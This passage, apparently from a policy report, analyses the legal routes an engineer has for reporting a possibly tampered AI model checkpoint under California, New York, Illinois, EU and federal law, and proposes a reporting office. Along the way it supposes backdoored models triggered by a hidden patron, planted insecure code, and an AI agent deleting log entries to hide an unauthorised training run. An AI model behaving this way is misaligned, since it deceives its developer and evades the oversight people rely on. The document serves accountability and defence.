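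The power to delay a release is the hardest part to agree on, because a company would worry about losing time to competitors that hadn't joined. A developer could start without that power by depositing signed hashes of its model files with an outside firm and having any mismatch reported automatically to an independent director. The culprit could then no longer make an altered file look genuine by changing the hash in the company's own records.

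## Reporting to government under laws in force

If the engineer reports to a government, their legal protection depends on which official they tell and what they allege. As of December 2026, the AI laws of California and the European Union are in force, and those of New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. That list is nearly a year old, so an engineer at another company should ask a lawyer whether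 their employer now qualifies.

### Who can report, and to whom

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from punishing a "covered employee" for certain disclosures, or from using a policy or contract to prevent those disclosures. The definition on FindLaw limits the term to employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI thinks this could include everyone who works on information security, or only the few safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may have to decide. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility.

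The engineer checks model files before release, which sounds like managing such a risk. Companies must tell covered employees about their rights, either by posting a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year. If the engineer has received a written notice, they can argue that the company already considers them covered. The law does not cover contractors, even those who do safety testing.

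A covered employee can report to:

- the California Attorney General;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The release manager and the training lead qualify only if they fit one of the last two descriptions. An independent director arguably has authority over the engineer, though SB 53 doesn't mention directors as recipients. The list doesn't include an evaluator such as METR, a trustee without authority over staff, or a journalist. The Institute for Law & AI doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress.

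An older statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects every employee in California. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that it covers reports of a suspected violation of any state or federal statute. The employee can report to a government agency, a superior or a colleague who can investigate the violation. Violations of SB 53 count. An engineer therefore needs to be a covered employee under SB 53 only if they can point to a danger but not to a violation.

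### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. Section 1107.1, as published on FindLaw, makes an exception for any officer or director the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

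The exception would not help an engineer who sensibly accuses nobody, because a neutral report about a mismatched hash would go to every officer, including one who had ordered the change. The section also does not expressly exclude an accused head of security who is neither an officer nor a director, and who might run the channel. Read literally, the exception only removes the company's duty to share the report with an accused executive and does not forbid anyone from sharing it.

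SB 53 doesn't require the company to keep the report from people who had access to the checkpoint, but a written request asking it to do so would make it harder for the company to claim later that nobody saw the conflict of interest.

The deadlines are also too long for a launch in eleven days. If the company briefs its directors on one fixed date each quarter, there is about a 12% chance that the date falls before the launch. The first monthly update could arrive nearly three weeks after the launch.

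An employee may use the channel after forming a suspicion in good faith, but the ban on retaliation protects only employees with "reasonable cause to believe", which is a stricter test. The Institute for Law & AI points out that someone could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53. The law also doesn't stop a company from trying to identify the reporter.

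### Whether the invented case qualifies

SB 53's Labor Code provisions treat an unauthorised change to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. Nobody outside the company has used the altered checkpoint yet. A lawyer could argue that overwriting a file that cost millions of dollars to make is itself property damage, but that argument is untested, and the original may survive in a backup.

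Even if the argument succeeded, it would not by itself protect the engineer's report. The whistleblower section uses "critical safety incident" to define which employees are covered, but it protects only reports about a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The Institute for Law & AI reads this definition as excluding any cyberattack, murder or theft that a person directs the model to commit,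 however large.

| What the altered model might do | Would it count as a catastrophic risk? |
| --- | --- |
| Help users build a biological weapon, because somebody removed its refusals | Yes, if the danger is large enough |
| Attack computer networks on its own initiative to help a hidden patron | Probably, if the damage could pass the threshold |
| Attack the same networks when its patron sends a trigger | Probably not, because a person directs it |
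| Write insecure code that spies later exploit | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Disobey its developer and users in favour of a patron | Perhaps, as evading control, but only if mass harm could follow |
| Slant its answers towards one politician | No |

A backdoor is harder to fit into the definition than a model that causes harm unprompted, because a person usually triggers it. The definition also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a report might fail if a federal agency had lawfully asked for the change.

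The engineer doesn't know which row of the table applies, or whether any does. A mismatched hash and a deleted log entry are far from enough to show a specific danger to more than 50 people.

The case looks different if an AI agent deleted the log entry. A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring is a critical safety incident, even if nobody gets hurt, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deleting one entry probably wouldn't show such a risk, but deleting one to hide an unauthorised training run might.

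### Reporting a broken promise instead

The engineer has a better chance with a more modest allegation, that the company broke its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish such a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by "internal or external parties". Failing to follow the framework therefore violates state law, and any employee in California can report that violation under section 1102.5.

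Suppose the framework requires two people to approve every change to a release candidate, and the engineer has searched the change records and found no approval. The engineer can allege that the release file differs from the recorded one and that the company appears not to have followed its approval rule, without having to show who made the change or that the model is dangerous. This allegation is also more likely to be true than one of sabotage, because a careless but innocent fix would break the approval rule too.

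How well this works depends on the framework's wording. If the framework says only that the company uses "industry-standard controls", one successful change to the weights doesn't prove that the company violated it. The company could also answer that it had the promised controls and that a rogue employee got around them. But the engineer only needs reasonable cause to believe that there was a violation.

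A false statement could be a second violation. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of how it followed its framework, and SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. An executive who didn't know about the mismatch could rely on this exception, but one who repeated the claim after reading the engineer's report would struggle to do so. A dated internal report therefore strengthens any later report to the state.

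### What the engineer and the state can do

If the company fires the engineer, it will probably give a reason other than the report, such as sharing a log extract with a lawyer. Under SB 53, the engineer must first show that the report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. A record of dismissing everyone who shares logs would help its case. An engineer who kept to notes and hashes gives the company less to use as a reason for dismissal.

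A judge can order temporary relief, such as stopping a dismissal, if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. An employee who wins the case can also recover lawyers' fees.

The state can fine a company at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, and up to $1 million for breaking the framework. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $10,000 in less than eleven minutes. The Institute for Law & AI expects employee lawsuits to deter retaliation more than the fine does.

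It is less clear what the Attorney General would do with the engineer's report. Staff on the office's whistleblower hotline refer calls to whichever government body seems appropriate. The Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if the report describes a danger but no violation of law. It also warns that the state channels don't guarantee anonymity or confidentiality. The hotline statute, section 1102.7, requires confidentiality, but only during the initial review.

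A report that the company violated its framework gives the Attorney General grounds to sue. A suit could lead to a fine months or years later, but the engineer needs the launch delayed within days. California's unfair-competition law lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, but a judge could well refuse to delay the launch because of one hash.

The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement relies on media reports, tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. By contrast, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, describes a law that leaves companies to design their own safety practices and gives public bodies the power to check them.

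For now, the campaigners' description fits the invented case better, because no official would compare the checkpoints unless somebody reported the mismatch. Singer and colleagues themselves say California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

They also list choices the state has yet to make, including how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. A detailed framework would make a breach easier for the engineer to recognise, and a good sorting system might get a report about a release candidate to a specialist before launch day. California seems to be hiring such specialists, since one of the report's writers has moved to its Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' incident reports.

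### New York

New York's AI law, the RAISE Act, has no whistleblower section. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that must accept incident reports from companies and the public. The office must review the companies' reports and "may" review the public's. A change to a model's weights is an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so an altered but unreleased checkpoint wouldn't qualify.

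An engineer in New York would do better with section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is already in force. According to the text on FindLaw, it protects employees who tell a supervisor or a public body about an employer's practice that they reasonably believe is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no 50-person threshold. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* confirms that the law also covers former employees and independent contractors.

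Section 740 normally requires the employee to make a good-faith effort to notify a supervisor before going to a public body, and to give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem. That would be dangerous when the supervisor may be the culprit. The law waives the requirement if the employee reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment, if the supervisor already knows and won't act, or if the danger is imminent and serious. Of the American laws discussed here, this one deals most directly with the engineer's problem.

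Section 740 has a weakness in sabotage cases, because it covers an activity, policy or practice "of the employer". If one employee secretly alters a model, the company may be the victim. The engineer should therefore also report that the company is preparing to release a file it can't account for. The same wording would help under SB 53, which refers to dangers from the developer's own activities.

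### Illinois

Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower section. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds the state's emergency management agency to the permitted recipients of reports but leaves out California's provisions on lawyers' fees, the burden of proof and court orders. The companion amendment to the state's general Whistleblower Act may be more useful. It bans retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the AI law, and METR (2026) notes that it doesn't specify a recipient, so it may even protect someone who goes to the press.

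Illinois won't require companies to have a framework until 1 January 2028, after the rest of the law takes effect. For the first year, an engineer there may therefore have to base a report on a false statement by the company about catastrophic risk, rather than on a violation of its framework. Once the requirement starts, large developers must also pay for an annual independent audit of whether they follow their frameworks. An auditor could notice that nobody enforces the two-person rule, but would not necessarily examine the model itself.

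The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting mistake that could expose whistleblowers' reports to public-records requests. It exempts any employee report "made under Section 30" from these requests, but Section 30 is about how the act relates to other laws, and the provisions on employee reports are in Section 20. A court would probably apply the exemption to Section 20 reports. Until a court rules on this, a lawyer should ask the agency in writing to keep the report confidential.

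In *Regulating the Frontier*, an American Enterprise Institute study, Bailey (2026) defends the approach all three states take, arguing that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The drawback for the engineer is that a company held mainly to its own promises can make those promises vague.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
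| Law that protects the engineer | SB 53 and Labor Code section 1102.5 | Labor Law section 740 | AI Safety Measures Act and Whistleblower Act |
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | Yes, but the RAISE Act starts in January 2027 | The AI provisions start in January 2027 |
| Contractors | No | Yes | Not under the AI act |
| Danger the engineer can report without a violation | Catastrophic risk, by covered employees only | Substantial and specific danger to the public | Catastrophic risk, by covered employees only |
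| Must the engineer tell the company first? | No | Usually, unless evidence is at risk or another exception applies | No |

### The European route

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 87 applies the EU Whistleblower Directive to reports of breaches of the Act. According to Kodama and Chen, employees with contracts under EU law can enforce the Directive's protections from August 2026. According to METR's July 2026 update, the European AI Office, part of the European Commission, could begin enforcing the developers' duties on 2 August.

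The engineer still has to identify a breach. The best fit is Article 55, which requires developers of these models to provide adequate cybersecurity. Most large developers have also signed a code of practice that explains how to comply and requires them to plan for insider threats. An engineer in Paris could report that somebody changed a release candidate without approval and that the company's controls didn't prevent it. That alone doesn't prove that the security was inadequate, but the directive protects people who had reasonable grounds to believe their report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

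The engineer can go to an outside authority without telling the company. The AI Office launched an online tool for such reports in November 2025, and it accepts anonymous reports. The directive gives people who report to EU bodies the same protection as those who report to national authorities. It also covers contractors, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer retaliation, none of whom SB 53 protects. An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool too, but would probably have to rely on American law if the company retaliated.

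Authorities generally have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and eventually restrict a model's sale in the EU. These powers don't guarantee a decision within eleven days.

Article 15 of the directive lets a whistleblower go public in three cases. The first is when the person has reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time. The second is when the person reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The third is when reporting to an authority would carry a risk of retaliation or have little prospect of success, for example because somebody may conceal or destroy evidence or the authority may be colluding with the culprit.

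The last ground suits the problem of a compromised recipient unusually well, because it also covers compromised public authorities. If the engineer had reason to think that a government had arranged for the model to favour it, and the only competent authority answered to that government, going to a newspaper first could be lawful.

The argument for going public is weaker in the invented case. The storage team has kept the files and a lawyer has the hash, so an authority could still investigate after the culprit learned of the report. The engineer also has no sign that any authority is involved. Before publishing anything, the engineer should at least report to the AI Office and ask for urgent action. If somebody deleted the retained copies in the meantime, the argument would become much stronger.

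### When a federal agency is the right recipient

The FBI is the natural agency to report to if the engineer suspects an intruder, a stolen login or a foreign intelligence service. Federal law makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation by sending it a command, and defines damage to include impairing the integrity of data. Replacing a checkpoint could fit that definition even if the culprit had a valid login. If a chief executive ordered the change, the FBI might see it as a dispute over who can authorise such changes and decline to investigate.

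Agents would normally treat the company as the victim and contact its lawyers or security team, which could tip off the culprit. The engineer's lawyer should explain this risk in the first conversation and suggest a safe contact, such as an independent director. The report must also claim only what the evidence supports, since knowingly lying to a federal agent is a crime. Another federal statute makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to deliberately retaliate against someone for giving law enforcement truthful information about a possible federal offence. Only prosecutors can enforce that statute, so the engineer can't use it to get their job back.

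The SEC is the right agency if the company has misled investors. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Its employees can now use the Sarbanes-Oxley protections for staff of public companies, and its statements to investors about model security matter more. The SEC could punish false statements, but it has no expertise in comparing checkpoints and no direct power over a model's release.

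If the company sells the model to the federal government, the engineer can also go to the inspector general of the agency that bought it. Two statutes, one for civilian contracts and one for defence contracts, protect contractors' employees who report a violation of law related to a contract or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They cover reports to inspectors general, members of Congress and the officials who manage the contract, among others. The contract manager could be the most useful, because the agency can refuse to install the model until the company explains the mismatch.

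| What the engineer suspects | Best first federal recipient | What it can do before the release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An intruder, a stolen login or a foreign agent | FBI | Secure evidence and warn a trustworthy person at the company |
| False statements to investors about model security | SEC | Little |
| A tampered model that a federal agency is about to use | The agency's inspector general or contract manager | Delay the agency's own use of it |
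| An executive's breach of company rules, with no link to the above | Possibly none | Nothing certain |

An employee whose suspicions fall in the last row may have to rely on state authorities. The Institute for Law & AI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks as such. California officials have proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, according to Hashim and colleagues, but those proposals are not law.

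### What the company must report itself

The three state laws require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the government, but they require a report of a change to the weights only once somebody has died or been injured. California's rule for companies is narrower on this point than its definition for whistleblowers, which also includes property damage.

| Rule | When the company must report changed weights | Deadline | If the clock started on day 3 |
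| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | After death or injury | 15 days | Day 18, four days after release |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | After death or injury | 72 hours | Day 6 |
| Illinois's act, from 2027 | After death or injury | 72 hours | Day 6 |
| EU code of practice | After a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | Day 8 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months. A company could mention the tampering in the summary but has no specific duty to.

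Only the European code might require a report about the invented case before the launch. Its list of serious cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of weights, and secretly altering them seems at least as serious. The company could argue that it has found only a mismatch and doesn't yet know whether there was a breach. Similarly, a rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 requires listed companies in the US to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This gives them some control over when the four days begin.

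These duties have a flaw if the culprit is senior, because the company's lawyers and executives decide whether there is anything to report. The engineer can make it harder to suppress a report by recording exactly when the release manager received the evidence. If the company misses a deadline, that record helps show when it knew. The failure to report may itself be a violation that the engineer can report to the state or the AI Office.

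## Proposed government reporting channels

Under current law, an engineer can tell several public bodies about the mismatched hash, but none of them has to send a specialist to examine the checkpoint. Members of Congress have proposed several measures that would fill part of this gap, though none had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

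### Where the proposals stand

The oldest proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792), which Republican senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025. It went to the Senate committee that handles labour law. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to Grassley's office in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 the bill tracker Legisletter still listed no action after the referral.

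Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then tried to attach similar protections to the annual defence authorisation bill. The Congressional Record for 24 June 2026 lists their amendment among hundreds that the Senate "ordered to lie on the table", meaning senators could call it up later but had not adopted it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792 and as having the best chance of a vote. Congress often settles the defence bill in December, so a lawyer advising an engineer should check the final text.

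Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved by committees that summer had reached the House floor.

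### What the texts offer an employee

S. 1792 and the House draft share most of their wording on retaliation. Both protect current and former employees and independent contractors. They are protected when they report to regulators, law enforcement agencies, the US Attorney General, members and committees of Congress, their supervisor, or anyone at the employer whom they reasonably believe can investigate or stop the misconduct. The release manager and the training lead would probably both qualify. Journalists, outside evaluators and bodies such as Anthropic's Trust are not on the list.

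Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test for protection in S. 1792 as good faith. The bill's text sets a stricter test, reasonable belief, so an honest but careless accuser could go unprotected.

An employee who suffers retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could ask for a jury trial in federal court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Remedies include reinstatement, double back pay and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into arbitration. But both texts borrow their complaint procedure from an aviation-safety law that normally allows only 90 days to file. The department must also notify everyone named in the complaint, so naming a suspected saboteur would alert that person.

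| | S. 1792 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Employees and contractors, current and former | The same | The sponsors' summary lists no protection for employees |
| What they can report | Breaches of federal law, security lapses that could allow theft, and failures to respond to a serious danger | Breaches of federal law, and possibly serious dangers | Companies, not employees, have the main reporting duties |
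| Main remedies | Reinstatement and double back pay | The same | Fines on companies |
| Who would receive a report | No new office | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A federal incident-reporting system |

The entries for the FRONTIER Act follow its sponsors' summary, which lists risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Trahan's office, 2026) also lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day and emergency orders from the Secretary of Commerce when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Such an order could matter more to the engineer than any rule about back pay, but two unexplained traces would hardly show that a catastrophe is imminent.

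S. 1792 also has a gap for tampering. It defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone acquire advanced AI "by theft or other means", and altering a model isn't acquiring it. To meet that definition, the engineer would have to argue that anyone able to overwrite the checkpoint could also have copied it, which is often true.

### Reporting a danger before any harm

The more useful part of S. 1792 for this case is its protection for people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. If the law protected only reports of violations, the engineer would first have to identify a violation, which is hard if a chief executive ordered the change, because the order may break no rule about AI and nobody has been hurt yet.

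Sayidali and colleagues similarly argue that an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in and warned the government might have had no protection, because the danger was not itself illegal. The Institute for Law & AI also considers the bill's coverage of dangers its most important feature. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify.

The phrase comes from the law that protects federal employees, so courts have already applied it. In a 2008 decision about Teresa Chambers, a police chief dismissed after warning about staff shortages, a federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The engineer has a strong case on timing, since the release is eleven days away. Likelihood and seriousness are harder to show, because the engineer doesn't know what the change does. If testers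 found a trigger that made the model write insecure code for hospitals, the danger would be much more specific.

Another difficulty is that S. 1792 protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, not reports of the danger itself. On day 3 the company hasn't failed to respond, because nobody has told it anything. Read literally, the bill might therefore not protect the engineer's first report, though it would protect a second one made after the company had ignored the first. AIWI and CARMA (2026), two organisations that studied whistleblower laws in other countries, want Congress to delete the quoted phrase.

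The House draft leaves the danger clause out of its definition of an AI violation. But it covers any disclosure that the statute for federal employees protects, including disclosures of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A court might conclude that this protects private engineers who report such dangers, or it might decide that a rule written for civil servants doesn't apply to them.

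### Gaps and objections

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch think S. 1792 is the strongest of the proposals, but they see three significant gaps because the bills don't address all the pressures that keep AI employees quiet. One such pressure is the contract an employee signs on leaving. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. S. 1792 would make a waiver of the rights it grants unenforceable, but a company could still ask an employee to sign one, and an employee without a lawyer might believe it was binding.

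AIWI, which Koch leads, therefore wants an outright ban on impeding reports, like the one the SEC enforces in finance. It also wants judges to be able to stop retaliation early, and it wants protection for people who go public after other channels have failed or when the danger is imminent and serious. S. 1792 also has gaps in whom and what it covers. The only legal violations it covers are federal, so an engineer reporting that a company broke its SB 53 framework would have to rely on the bill's danger clause. It protects evaluators only against whoever pays them. If METR's staff reported what they saw at OpenAI, the bill wouldn't stop OpenAI from cutting off their access.

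Companies' most serious objection is that S. 1792 could expose their secrets. The bill would protect a report to any law enforcement agency or any member of Congress, without requiring the recipient to have secure systems or keep the report confidential. A description of how someone got around the signing system could reach an ordinary congressional inbox. The bill could also leave the engineer unprotected, because it covers only "lawful" acts. The existing trade-secret immunity covers reports of suspected violations of law, and a report about a danger may not allege one. The company could therefore argue that handing over a log extract was unlawful and that the bill didn't protect it.

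It would be better to give employees one secure place to report, and to let them start with facts that reveal almost nothing, such as the checkpoint's hash, than to delete the danger clause. Deleting it would leave the engineer with no protected way to describe the risk.

The second worry is that many reports could be mistaken. If 100 engineers reported the two signs in the invented case, and 9% of such cases were sabotage, 91 would be reporting an honest mistake. With the error rates assumed earlier, a search for a properly dated approval would quickly close about 64 of those 91 cases, but would also wrongly close one real case. That would leave about 35 reports, 8 of them real. Nobody needs to be suspended or named for this first check, so a false alarm can do little harm if the recipient is competent.

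The third objection is that federal and state rules would overlap. S. 1792 has no clause that displaces state law, so an engineer could use both. For three years, the House draft would stop states from enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of AI models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this ban could displace the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

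State laws of general application would remain in force, including New York's section 740 and California's section 1102.5. Engineers who now rely on SB 53 could lose that protection and get a federal one with a less certain danger standard instead. A single national rule would be simpler for companies with offices in several states, but Congress could protect whistleblowers without overriding state law, as S. 1792 does.

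### Protection without anyone to read the report

A ban on retaliation protects employees who report, but it doesn't give any official the job of reading a report about altered weights or the skill to understand one. S. 1792 only bans retaliation, so an engineer could send a protected email to a regulator and get no answer before the company releases the model.

The House draft would give a statutory basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, and authorise $100 million a year for it. The draft counts any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if nobody has been hurt. That definition would cover the invented case if the change was unauthorised, whereas none of the three state laws clearly covers it. The Center would have 180 days from the act's passage to set up a confidential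 way for companies and the public to report such incidents.

But the Center's director must review reports from companies and only "may" review those from the public. The draft gives employees no separate status, so the director could decline to review the engineer's report but would have to review one filed for the company by the executive who ordered the change. A company would also have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, as under SB 53.

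The draft doesn't expressly let the Center's staff enter a company or copy a checkpoint. Licensed auditors would have access to systems, records and staff, and the director could order an extra audit after an incident. But the company would hire the auditor, and the first regular audit wouldn't be due until a year after the act passed. The audit and incident sections would expire two years after that.

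Another Senate bill, proposed by Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand, would require faster reporting from companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). These companies would have to disclose sabotage of their models and say who has access to the weights. They would have 72 hours to report national-security incidents such as the theft of weights. Again, the company would be responsible for reporting. The bill might not cover Anthropic, which the Pentagon left out of its May 2026 agreements.

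The House version of the defence bill would also create an AI incident programme at the Pentagon. No federal programme now monitors such incidents comprehensively, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026).

### The intelligence agencies' urgent-concern route

Two older government channels show what a better-designed one might do and where it might fail. One lets employees and contractors of US intelligence agencies take an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse involving classified information, to the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible. If it does, it goes to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to pass it to the congressional intelligence committees. If the inspector general rejects it, the person who reported it can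 still approach the committees after giving notice and following instructions for protecting secrets.

This system has useful features for handling reports that involve an AI company's secrets. Staff with security clearances receive the report, the deadlines are fixed, and the report eventually reaches a different branch of government. But it passes through the director's office before it gets there, and the director may be compromised.

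In August 2019 an intelligence employee filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found it credible and sent it to the acting director of national intelligence, Joseph Maguire, after 14 days. Maguire held it back after the Justice Department advised that it wasn't legally an urgent concern. Atkinson told the congressional intelligence committees that a complaint existed, and they received it on 25 September, 44 days after the employee filed it instead of the intended 21. Trump dismissed Atkinson the following April.

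Congress has since given the inspector general sole authority to decide what counts as an urgent concern, which removes one of the excuses used in 2019. But the president can still dismiss the inspector general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at various agencies in one night. The route also depended on Atkinson being willing to tell Congress that his superior was withholding something, and a more timid official might have waited.

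Few AI engineers could use this channel, because the complaint has to concern an intelligence activity. The channel's main lesson for an AI office is that no single official should be able to stop a report from reaching the second recipient.

### The nuclear regulator's allegation programme

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) deals with a problem closer to the engineer's, since it takes reports from the staff of private companies about technical dangers. Anyone can report a concern by phone, by letter or to NRC inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants. A coordinator records the allegation and tries to limit who learns the person's identity. A review board of managers and specialists then decides what to do, normally within 30 days, though it can meet much sooner if the danger is urgent. The NRC aims to resolve most technical concerns within about six months.

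The board can send its own inspectors, open an investigation of suspected wrongdoing, or ask the company to investigate and report back. The NRC's handbook advises against asking the company if that could reveal who made the report, compromise an investigation, or give the allegation to the managers it concerns. Reports about a tampered model need almost exactly the same rule.

The programme also separates protecting employees who report problems from receiving their reports. An employee fired for reporting complains to the Labor Department, which can order reinstatement. The NRC can fine the company for retaliation, but its main task is to find out whether the plant is safe, and it needn't wait for the employment dispute to end.

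The programme has failed most clearly when referring allegations to the company involved. In March 2007 the NRC received a letter alleging that guards at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. It asked the plant's operator, Exelon, to investigate, and closed the case when Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the claim. A guard named Kerry Beal then filmed colleagues asleep, and the NRC acted after a television station obtained the video. The NRC did not lack access, since inspectors were already stationed at the plant, but it had relied on Exelon to investigate itself.

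In the 1990s, the engineer George Galatis complained that Millstone, a nuclear plant in Connecticut, was moving hot fuel into its storage pool in ways its licence didn't allow. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about the practice for years, but had grown used to it and hadn't stopped it. Inspectors who regularly work with one AI company could similarly come to regard unrecorded late fixes as normal.

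| Channel | Main deadline | If the clock starts on day 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence agencies: inspector general's decision | 14 days | Day 17 |
| Intelligence agencies: report reaches Congress | 21 days | Day 24 |
| NRC: normal review board | About 30 days | Day 33 |
| House draft: company reports an incident | 15 days | Day 18 |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill: company reports a national-security incident | 72 hours | Day 6 |

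The model ships on day 14. Only the last deadline falls before that, and it depends on the company to admit the problem.

### An information-sharing centre

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the Department of Homeland Security establish an information sharing and analysis centre for AI. Several industries, including banking, already have one. Member companies report attacks to their industry's centre and receive warnings based on what other members have seen. The AI centre would let frontier developers and national-security agencies exchange intelligence about threats.

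Such a centre could help with an attack from outside. Suppose three developers each found that somebody had used a stolen login to delete the record of a short training run. Each might treat it as carelessness, but a centre that received all three reports could recognise a campaign. A proposed House amendment (2026) would remove one obstacle by exempting companies from antitrust law when they share information about AI security risks. It would also let them coordinate a delay in releasing models if they first notified the Attorney General.

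However, the members are companies, and a company usually takes part through its security team, which may be compromised in the hypothetical case. Even if the engineer reached the centre directly, the centre might alert all members, including the company under suspicion. A warning that "a developer has found a replaced checkpoint" would be enough for the culprit to recognise the case.

The centre would therefore need a separate route for employees, run by staff who don't report to the members and can keep a case out of the shared alerts. It would be simpler to have a government office take employees' reports and pass the centre a general description of the attack once the evidence was safe.

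### What a working office would need

An office for reports of model tampering could be small, because it would first need to establish only whether the release file matches the recorded one and whether anyone approved the difference. It wouldn't have to prove that the model contains a backdoor, which Lamerton and Roger's audits suggest it often couldn't do.

The government office first needs a secure way to receive reports. The engineer should be able to report from a personal device, by post or in person, without sending any company file. The form could ask for the model file's hash and storage location, the release date, and the names or roles of people the office should not contact. The office could later compare the hash with those of the company's files. No one at the office should contact the company until two officials have agreed on who there is safe to contact.

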